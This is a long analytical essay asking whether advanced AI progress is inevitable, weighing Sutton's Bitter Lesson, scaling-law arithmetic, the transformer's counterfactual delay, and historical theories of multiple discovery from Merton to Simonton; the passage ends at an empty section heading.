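# Compute-driven progress and the bitter lesson as an argument that advanced AI is inevitable

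## What does it mean to call AI progress inevitable?

Since about 2010, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and their systems have become far more capable. Some researchers and entrepreneurs infer that the pace of progress depends largely on computing power and the money behind it, so advanced AI would arrive at about the same time no matter who worked on it. They often start from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) on the success of general methods that exploit computation. Other writers reply that particular discoveries and decisions shaped the field and could have gone differently. The two camps disagree partly about the evidence and partly because the word "inevitable" covers several claims of very different strength.

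The transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, is a convenient test case. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote.) A group of researchers at Google published the design in 2017. One of them, Noam Shazeer, said in an interview, The Batch's *AI Transformed*, that he heard colleagues in the hallway proposing to replace LSTMs with "attention" and joined in at once. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a text one step at a time, and attention is a mechanism that relates the different parts of a text to one another.

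If he had taken another corridor, or the authors had never met, today's systems might be years behind where they are. Or they might be only a few months behind, or on time, because another team would have published much the same design. Each of these is an estimate of a counterfactual delay, meaning how much later something would have happened without a given person, laboratory or event.

At a 2024 panel that the chipmaker NVIDIA hosted and wrote up, Shazeer compared the older networks to the steam engine and the transformer to internal combustion. The industrial revolution would have been possible on steam, he said, "but it would just have been a pain". So he thinks AI could have advanced without the transformer. He did not say how many more years that would have taken, and either side of the argument could cite his remark.

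### Four claims under one word

People usually use "advanced AI" to mean something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Someone who calls it inevitable may mean that it will arrive at some point, that it will arrive around a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that certain people will build it.

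The mildest of these claims is that advanced AI will arrive eventually, which leaves the date open. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest recent statement of inevitability. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Yet they concede that barriers can delay progress, and they put no upper limit on the delay, though they argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible.

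A stronger claim is that advanced AI would arrive at about the same time even if any particular inventor or laboratory dropped out. But even if it would arrive around 2032 whatever anyone does, its form could still vary. Developers might build autonomous agents that replace workers or tools that assist them, and the underlying design might be a transformer or something else. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a real choice between agents and tools, because a machine that needs no human worker is so much more useful that somebody will build it. In his reply to their essay, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects this "total technological determinism" and thinks that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. The two sides would still disagree about this even if they agreed on when advanced AI will arrive.

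Even if the form of advanced AI were settled, who builds it could remain open. If economic pressure forces autonomous agents into existence by a given year, an American company might build them first, or a Chinese one, or a government. The Mechanize essay leaves this open, since the only choice it recognises is whether to hasten the change oneself or wait for others to do it. Governments act as if the builder were still undecided. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) surveys such measures and describes control over computing power as a way to influence which AI systems developers build, when they build them, and who the developers are. The list does not include whether advanced AI arrives at all.

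Evidence that an invention was bound to arrive around a certain date can weaken the claim that a particular team was bound to make it. If several teams were ready to invent the transformer in 2017, it was fairly certain to appear around then, but less certain which team would get the credit and the head start.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems. They usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware performs per second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

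Training sets a network's parameters. Roughly, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. A training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer from the finished model, but Sastry and colleagues judge that answering users takes most AI compute overall because there are so many users.

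Developers can get a better model by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance, so a method that needs half as much as the old one has a gain of 2. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by all the gains since some reference date.

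The October 2026 revision of the 80,000 Hours article estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Together, these make effective compute grow twelvefold a year. Citing all of that growth as proof that hardware drives progress is a mistake, because the threefold gain comes from people finding better methods, and only the fourfold growth comes from chips and money.

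### A scaling law, worked through

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, build on a widely used one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. It is low when the model gives high probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra error due to the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error due to finite data. Researchers find A, B, E, a and b by training many models and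 fitting a curve to the results.

Training a network takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP of compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in roughly four more operations when the program calculates how to correct the parameters.

Suppose E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 800, and both exponents are one third. These constants are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and aren't fitted to any real model. A model with a billion parameters and eight billion training tokens then has a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Now suppose the model and the data each grow eightfold, three times in a row.

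| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Loss (L) | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 | 8% |
| 8 billion | 64 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 2.1 | 12% |
| 64 billion | 512 billion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 1.9 | 15% |
| 512 billion | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 17% |

Each row uses 64 times as much compute as the row above it and halves the error above the floor of 1.7. The gains are dependable, but each one takes more compute than the last. On the chip described earlier, running at full speed, the first model would take about 13 hours to train and the last about 400 years, or two weeks on ten thousand such chips. Loss also doesn't directly measure anything a user would notice. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do, though performance on many tests has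 risen fairly steadily as compute has grown.

### What the formula leaves out

All four rows of the table describe the same method. The whole argument about inevitability depends on this, because a scaling law describes how one method performs with more compute, and it doesn't show who will find the method or pay for the compute.

The constants in a scaling law depend on the network's design. Hoffmann's law applies to standard transformers, and Ho and colleagues note that recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, scale differently. The difference can be large. If an older network in the example had exponents of one sixth instead of one third, halving its reducible error would take 4,096 times the compute rather than 64 times. A smooth curve for the transformer therefore cannot show what would have happened without it.

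The last row of the table takes about 260,000 times as much compute as the first. The formula gives the loss to expect from using that much compute, but boards, investors and governments will decide whether to pay for it.

One way to fill the gap is to include invention in the formula, and Ho and colleagues do something like this. They replace N with an effective model size, N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is a rate estimated from the data. They treat D in the same way, so each parameter and each token counts for more every year. This is about as close as anyone comes to writing the inevitability of AI progress as an equation, and two of the three founders of Mechanize, Besiroglu and Erdil, co-wrote the paper. But the year is a proxy for the work of everyone who published a better method between 2012 and 2023. The fit summarises what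 those people achieved, and it cannot show whether the trend would have held without some of them.

### From a gain to a delay

In the same paper, Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and equate this to nearly two years of algorithmic progress in the field. The interval is wide, and they warn that their statistical model is poorly suited to judging single innovations, so the two-year figure may not tell us how much the field would have been delayed if the transformer's authors had never met.

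It is not the answer, because the rest of the field would have kept advancing. If compute grew fourfold a year and the older networks could make full use of it, developers would have made up a factor of 7.2 in about seventeen months by buying more chips. If other algorithmic improvements also added a threefold gain each year, it would have taken under ten months. If a second team had published the same design half a year later, the delay would have been about half a year, whatever the size of the gain.

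All these figures assume that the other trends would have continued unchanged, which may be false. Ho and colleagues suggest that their figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier for developers to use more compute productively. In that case, developers without the transformer would have had less reason to buy chips, and the delay could be much longer than two years. Sastry and colleagues add in a footnote that the inventors of the transformer used amounts of data and compute similar to what had been available before. If so, the hardware made the invention possible but did not determine when it happened, and the idea might have come earlier as easily as later.

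### The compute-driven view and the contingency view

On the compute-driven view, compute and investment largely determine the course of AI progress, because extra compute improves any method that scales and lets many teams search for the next one. The absence of any one inventor or laboratory would therefore barely change the timing or the outcome.

On the contingency view, particular discoveries, people or decisions could have substantially changed the timing or outcome of AI progress, because compute achieves little without a method that can use it and someone willing to pay for it. Some of those discoveries and decisions might easily have come much later or gone differently, with lasting effects.

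The compute-driven view and the contingency view are both compatible with advanced AI arriving eventually, and one can hold the first about timing and the second about who builds it. They conflict over how much the transformer's inventors mattered. Someone who takes the compute-driven view should expect that the field would have lost only months without them, while the contingency view allows for a delay of many years.

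## Does inevitability follow from the bitter lesson?

*The Bitter Lesson* is a two-page essay that Sutton posted on his website in March 2019. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. Andrej Karpathy's *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) calls the essay "a bit of biblical text" among developers of the leading language models. They judge whether a new idea is worth pursuing partly by asking whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit automatically from extra compute.

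Sutton argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to Moore's law, or more generally to the continued exponential fall in the price of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute and a few years to show results does best by building in what people already know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, Sutton writes, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available", and a method that can use it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

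### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton argues from four cases, the first of which is computer chess. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through a massive number of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture what human players understand about chess, and the result dismayed them. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

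Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by exploiting human knowledge of the game, and Sutton judges that these efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse". Search alone was not enough, though. The successful programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is without playing the game out.

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a hidden sequence of states and estimate the probabilities from data. The statistical systems won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate natural language processing. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple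 solid shapes, or distinctive points that researchers had defined by hand. Modern neural networks build in only convolution and a few invariances, and they perform much better.

Sutton draws four historical observations from these cases. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further progress. The breakthrough "eventually arrives" from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. He advises researchers to build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself, not what people have already discovered.

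### What Sutton does not claim

Sutton names two classes of method that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. He never writes that any method will work if the computer is big enough, and the losing programs in his examples also ran on computers that were getting cheaper. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all one needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Sutton's own explanation fits the soft reading. "You need fancy algorithms," he says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, provided that they scale with computation.

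Sutton doesn't discuss whether someone else would have invented the winning methods if their inventors had not. He writes "eventually" and "in the long run" rather than giving dates for future breakthroughs.

The sentence that matters most for inevitability comes at the end of Sutton's speech recognition example. He writes that the knowledge-based work turned out to be a waste when Moore's law had made massive computation available "and a means was found" to put it to good use. Falling prices explain why the compute was available, but not who found the means, how long it took, or whether it could have taken twenty years more. The compute-driven and contingency views disagree about exactly these questions.

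Go shows how hard it can be to separate the arrival of more compute from the invention of new methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a precursor in TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which used reinforcement learning. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), that AlphaGo was in some sense merely a scaling up of that process. He added that it took quite a lot of scaling up, as well as a new idea in how the program searched. So part of the method already existed and needed more compute, but someone still had to invent the rest. Sutton doesn't say how much each contributed to the twenty-year gap between the chess and Go victories.

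### The inference, premise by premise

Getting from the bitter lesson to the conclusion that advanced AI will arrive at about the same time no matter who works on it requires something like the following argument.

1. In the long run, general methods based on search and learning have beaten methods based on human knowledge. (Sutton supplies this.)
2. The same will hold for every ability that advanced AI requires. (Not supplied. Sutton writes as if the pattern were general, but he argues only from past cases.)
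3. Compute will keep growing fast, whatever particular companies and governments decide. (Supplied in part. Sutton appeals to falling prices and says nothing about decisions.)
4. Once there is enough compute for some method to work, somebody will soon find that method. (Not supplied.)
5. If the people who found it had been absent, others would have found it at about the same time. (Not supplied.)
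6. The amount of compute that advanced AI requires lies on the trend, at a point that particular discoveries barely move. (Not supplied.)

The argument looks valid, but the essay establishes at most the first premise and some of the third. The weaker claim that advanced AI will arrive eventually doesn't require the word "soon" or the premise that discoverers are replaceable, but it still requires someone to find the method at some point.

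Sutton has declined to extend the pattern into the future. He told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that compute plus general methods keeps winning, but asks how wide a range of problems this applies to. The question is fair because two of the four cases are board games. In chess and Go a program has the exact rules, so it can calculate what follows from any move and play itself as often as the hardware allows. Sutton pointed out to Sequoia Capital that exact rules are also available in mathematics, but not in most of the world. An agent that has to learn how its surroundings work before it can plan in them faces a harder problem, and he thinks the field has barely begun to solve it.

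The premise about compute is also weaker than it looks. Sutton still uses the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about 1.6-fold a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Cheaper computation at Sutton's rate would account for well under half of that growth, and most of the rest has to come from companies deciding to spend more. With slower growth in compute, a missing idea would delay progress for longer. If older networks could use the extra compute, developers would have needed about seventeen months to make up for not having the transformer at fourfold growth a year, but more than four years at 1.6-fold.

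### Brooks and the ingenuity that moved

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's post within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that Sutton counts only the kind of human ingenuity that the new methods make unnecessary and overlooks the kinds they require.

Brooks's leading example is convolution. A network that labels pictures should recognise a cat as readily in the left corner as on the right. Designers of convolutional networks build this in by sliding the same small filter across the whole picture, so that what the network learns about one place applies everywhere. For a picture of 200 by 200 pixels, connecting every pixel to every unit of an equally large layer would require 1.6 billion adjustable values, whereas a five-by-five filter has 25. Brooks thinks it would be pedantic to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere, and reckons that doing so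 would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks finds the same substitution elsewhere. People choose the architecture and the training regime, and they assemble and label huge data sets, which he regards as another way of building in knowledge. When they leave something out, the network performs worse. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Katherine Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, takes Brooks to show that none of the famous successes came from search and learning alone.

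Sutton has a good reply, at least as a defense of his own thesis. His essay names convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems still build in, and convolution is a much weaker assumption than a catalogue of edges and cylinders. A commenter on Brooks's post made much the same point, that filters a network learned from data beat those researchers designed by hand, even though people still have to put some knowledge into the network's structure. On this view, Brooks and Sutton are both right, and they disagree about which kinds of human input count as knowledge.

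But the reply does not show that advanced AI is inevitable. If general methods win only after somebody has designed a structure that lets them learn with the compute available, then progress depends on someone finding that design. Even if Sutton's essay is entirely correct, it leaves open how much longer computer vision would have gone without convolution if its inventors had done something else. Brooks was disputing Sutton's advice to researchers and did not ask this question, but his example raises it.

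Brooks's point about cost has held up less well. He wrote that the push to learn everything from data was putting AI beyond the reach of individuals and even large university departments, and that this was not sustainable. He also cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for a single chip's performance lengthening from one year towards twenty. Training compute kept growing anyway because large companies paid for many more chips, and Brooks misjudged how much they would spend. He was right, however, that the growth would depend on a few very large budgets, which Moore's law does not determine.

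### Choosing the winners afterwards

Sutton's examples are, by his own account, some of the most prominent, and in each a general method had already won by 2019. A problem to which people had applied compute for decades without success would not have made the list. It could not count against the lesson either, because in his fourth observation the breakthrough arrives "eventually", so one can always say that it has yet to come. To test the lesson properly, one would have to decide in advance which problems to include and which methods count as general.

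The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites two studies that rely less on hand-picked cases. One looked at twenty years of proceedings of CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, and found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's core principles. The other compared ways of improving actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods in which one part of the program chooses actions and another part judges them. Across a variety of tasks, general techniques for stabilizing network training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The second study is the stronger answer to the charge of selection because it compares rival methods on the same tasks, whereas conference proceedings include only published work, and general methods that fail tend not to be published. Both studies give some support to the first premise, but neither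 indicates how soon somebody will find a general method that works, so even a perfect record for the lesson would do little to strengthen the argument for inevitability.

### Sutton on large language models

Large language models are the standard modern example of the bitter lesson. When Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify scaling these models up, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson at all. He said they exploit massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn by imitating what people have written. Adding more of that knowledge improves them, which is satisfying, as it was for the chess researchers who built human knowledge into their programs. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he says would be another instance of the lesson.

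He objects to how the models learn. An animal learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, whereas a language model learns from examples of what a person would say. Its parameters stay fixed after training, however many people it talks to. He denies that it has a goal in any substantive sense, because predicting a word doesn't change the world, and he sees no standard for judging one answer better than another without a goal.

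By 2026 Sutton had a mixed view of language models. He told Sequoia Capital that they are a positive example of the bitter lesson because they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, and a negative one because the internet is finite and relying on it will eventually hold them back. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and said they account for 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his announcement that present deep learning methods need "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas".

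The scaling law from the previous section can illustrate the worry about a finite internet. The largest model in that example has a loss of 1.8, of which 0.05 is due to its limited size and 0.05 to the limited data. Increasing both eightfold, which takes 64 times the compute, lowers the loss to 1.75. If there were no more text, a bigger model could still reduce the loss due to size, but the 0.05 due to data would remain, so no amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.75. To go lower, developers would need a new source of data or a better method.

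They have been looking for both. One source is synthetic data, which programs generate. Javed answers that people still decide which synthetic data is worth having, and asks who would produce it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. A defender of the compute-driven view can say that money buys engineers as well as chips. That seems right, but it changes the claim, because progress is then driven by investment in skilled people and data as well as compute, and Moore's law doesn't make skilled people cheaper.

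### The replies to Sutton

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), gives the most developed answer. He agrees that the lesson is about methods that use compute effectively, not that developers should use as much of it as possible. He also concedes that language models use compute poorly in one respect, since they learn nothing while they answer users. But he rejects the sharp contrast between imitation and experience. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what people tend to say. Patel argues that they could not have done so from scratch, because the model needed some grasp of how people reason before it could succeed often enough to learn from its successes.

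Patel borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened the stock of human text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuel will run out, but no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo offers a closer parallel. It became superhuman after starting from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger still without using any. Sutton takes this as proof that human knowledge was a hindrance, whereas Patel observes that AlphaGo still surpassed every human player, and did so before AlphaZero.

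Patel's observation reveals a gap in the argument for inevitability, regardless of who is right about language models. The bitter lesson ranks methods by how well they do in the long run, but when advanced AI arrives depends on which method gets there first. Sutton's second observation is that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so the first advanced AI might come from a method that relies on it, even if such methods do worse in the long run.

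Karpathy takes a position between the two. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), he grants that language models are not a clean example of the bitter lesson, because people shape them at every stage by selecting data, fine-tuning the model and designing its rewards. But he doubts that animals support Sutton's alternative. Evolution shapes an animal's brain before birth, so the animal doesn't learn everything from its own experience either, and nobody yet knows whether a machine could.

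### When the source disputes the example

The people who cite Sutton may still be right despite his doubts, since he may be wrong about language models and others can apply his lesson without agreeing with him. But people who accept the lesson can disagree about whether language models, the most important AI systems today, follow it or go against it. If the lesson cannot settle that, it is a poor guide to which method will benefit most from more compute next, and even on the compute-driven view, progress depends on somebody picking a method that works.

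If Sutton is right, the field lacks a method for a network to keep learning without destroying what it already knows. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He thinks the big laboratories are stuck because a new approach would perform worse before it performed better, and their products do not allow for that. He also sees no research group that believes his aim of running a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts is possible, and people do not work on what they think is impossible. If so, the date of an advance depends a good deal on who attempts it, much as a contingency theorist would argue.

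Javed was explaining his new company to investors, and founders usually think their rivals have missed something. He also mentioned that many people explored related ideas between 2016 and 2018, though in more limited settings, which suggests that the method could come from somewhere other than Oak Lab. If language models did stop improving, the large laboratories would have a strong reason to move their money to whatever looked more promising, but how quickly they would find it is the same question the disputed premise raises.

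Suppose instead that Patel is right and language models lead to advanced AI first. Then progress will have depended heavily on text that people wrote for other purposes and on methods that someone had to devise for learning from it, as well as on compute. This is compatible with the compute-driven view, but we can't infer it from Sutton's four cases.

Sutton does believe it is inevitable that digital intelligence, or humans augmented by it, will succeed humanity as it now is. He argued to Patel that no government or organisation dominates the world and could arrange things otherwise, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. None of these four steps mentions compute or the bitter lesson. The argument relies instead on researchers' discoveries, and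 again gives no date beyond "eventually". In an IBM interview from the year he received the Turing Award, *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he said that more computing power is useful but not the core of intelligence, and that breakthroughs are still missing. He put the chance of human-level AI at one in four within five years and one in two within fifteen.

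## Why think that inventors and laboratories are replaceable?

Sutton does not explain why someone should soon find a workable method once there is enough compute for it, or why others would have found it if its inventors had not. Barnett and colleagues defend both claims by arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now. If so, an inventor or laboratory may be the first to develop a technology, but someone else would have developed it otherwise.

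### The order of inventions

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or an electric lamp before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, where players must acquire one invention before the next becomes available. Nobody designed the tree, so in their view inventors discover it and have little control over its shape.

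They add that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible, and are often invented twice. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. It seems the telephone would have arrived soon even without Bell.

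Isolated societies also arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, the concept of zero and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They point to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately into similar camera-like designs.

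All this is decent evidence that a technology will come and that it will take a certain form, but weaker evidence about when. The telescope was a simultaneous invention, since the first ones we know of date from 1608, when two Dutchmen applied for patents within weeks of each other. Yet Italian craftsmen were already making spectacles by about 1300. Barnett and colleagues could answer that lenses good enough for a telescope came much later. That may be right, but if an invention counts as "possible" only once every condition is in place, it is hard to find any that came late.

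The comparison with the Aztecs has a similar weakness. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and people in Mesoamerica began more than two thousand years later. The two regions differed in population, animals and much else, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to chance. Still, they were about as independent as two societies can be, and one took millennia longer than the other to develop writing.

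The three authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Their company sells automation, and if automation is coming anyway, they deserve little blame for building it. This is a reason to check their evidence, not to reject it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", but if engineers can accelerate automation, its date depends partly on what they do. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but responds to their comparison of humanity to a stream by noting that water can freeze on the way down, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

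### GPT-4 and the two-year gap

The essay gives one example of an AI invention that came soon after it became possible. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The first of these dates is rough. Converting chip revenue into FLOP requires assumptions about prices, which chips customers bought, and how many of them a single developer could have gathered in one place. The essay does not state these assumptions.

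A bigger difficulty is that the compute a model requires depends on the method. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer using the methods of 2020 would have needed nine times as much compute as OpenAI used two years later. If the available compute grew fourfold a year, hardware and methods together would have sufficed about eleven months after the date that Barnett and colleagues give, which leaves a gap of only thirteen months. This partly helps their case, because it means GPT-4 came even sooner after it became possible. But they arrive at 2020 only by assuming the methods of 2022, including the transformer, and the dispute is about whether those methods would have existed without the particular people who devised them.

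A single wait of two years is also little evidence about the average wait. Suppose that once an invention is possible, the chance that somebody makes it is the same every month. A wait of two years is then compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average wait of anything from about six months to about 79 years. Narrowing this range would require many such cases that weren't chosen because the wait was short.

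The two years are how long OpenAI took after the hardware was ready. Even a precise figure for this would not show how much longer the world would have waited without OpenAI, which depends on how close the next laboratory was.

### From Ogburn and Thomas to Merton

Sociologists argued a century ago that inventors in general are replaceable. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's paper "Are inventions inevitable?" listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. According to *Social Change*, an analysis of Ogburn's theory of culture, he reasoned that inventors draw on a stock of materials and concepts from their culture, and that this makes inventions possible "and in fact inevitable".

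In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1961) distinguished multiples, which are discoveries that several people make independently, often at about the same time, from singletons, which only one person makes. He held that multiples are the normal case and that singletons are the ones that need explaining. He even supposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

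Merton regarded even discoveries made by one person as multiples in principle, because he thought others were on their way to them and stopped when they heard the news. Scientists also worry a great deal about priority, which suggests that they expect somebody else to get there first. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Henry Cavendish's case is further evidence, since he left many of his discoveries unpublished and other people later made them without knowing of his work.

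Cavendish is a good test of whether inventors are replaceable because he left discoveries unpublished, so nobody else had a reason to stop looking for them. But rediscovery could take a long time. He found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827.

Merton's hypothesis may also be unfalsifiable, like Sutton's "eventually". Discoveries made independently by several people confirm it, and any discovery made by only one person can be explained as one that others would have made if that person had not made it first.

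Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on singletons but leave out his qualification. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that the inevitability of discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. So nobody can tell how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem before it is likely to be solved within a given time. Merton worried about funders who wanted to avoid paying for the same research twice. He warned that if they supported only one team, the discovery might become far from inevitable.

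Merton also denied that when several people make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous. Scientists often publish something that goes unnoticed until someone else finds it again, so a second discoverer makes it likelier that the field will take the idea up. He thought that other people would eventually make all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of lesser scientists. On this view nobody is irreplaceable, but losing one person could still set a field back by years if the others were few or busy with something else.

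### How chance alone produces multiples

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offered a different explanation of the same lists. Suppose that many people each have a small, separate chance of making a certain discovery. The number who make it then follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make the discovery, m is the average number who do, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! = 1). The result depends heavily on m.

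| People who make the discovery | Probability if m = 1 | Probability if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| One | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 18% | 22% |
| Three | 6% | 22% |
| Four or more | 2% | 35% |

If m is 1, people miss 37% of the possible discoveries, and about 42% of the discoveries they do make are multiples. A historian who looked only at the discoveries that were made might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable. If m is 3, people miss very few, but then triple discoveries should be as common as double ones.

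Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications with summaries, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He estimates that a possible discovery has a chance of over one third of being a "nullton", one that nobody makes, so m, the average number of times each is made, is below 1.1. In 1979 he compared several explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist, or spirit of the times, which is roughly Ogburn's explanation. He thought luck mattered so much that the theory of the great genius was no more tenable than social determinism.

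Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that discoverers do not work independently, because scientists communicate. Once one person has succeeded, others hear of it and turn to something else, so each discovery should make a second discovery of the same thing less likely. Simonton replied that, in the data, a first discovery makes a second very slightly more likely.

His own later work exposes a more serious problem. He ran six simulations of discovery, starting with the simplest and adding complications, such as scientists hearing about one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of double, triple and larger multiples, but they gave different numbers of nulltons, the discoveries nobody made. So we cannot work out the number of nulltons from a list of multiples, and the "over one third" figure comes from the choice of model.

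I think Simonton's argument succeeds against the inference from multiples to inevitability, because he gives a working model in which both multiples and failure are common. The argument does not establish that failure is common in reality.

### How often someone else has the same idea

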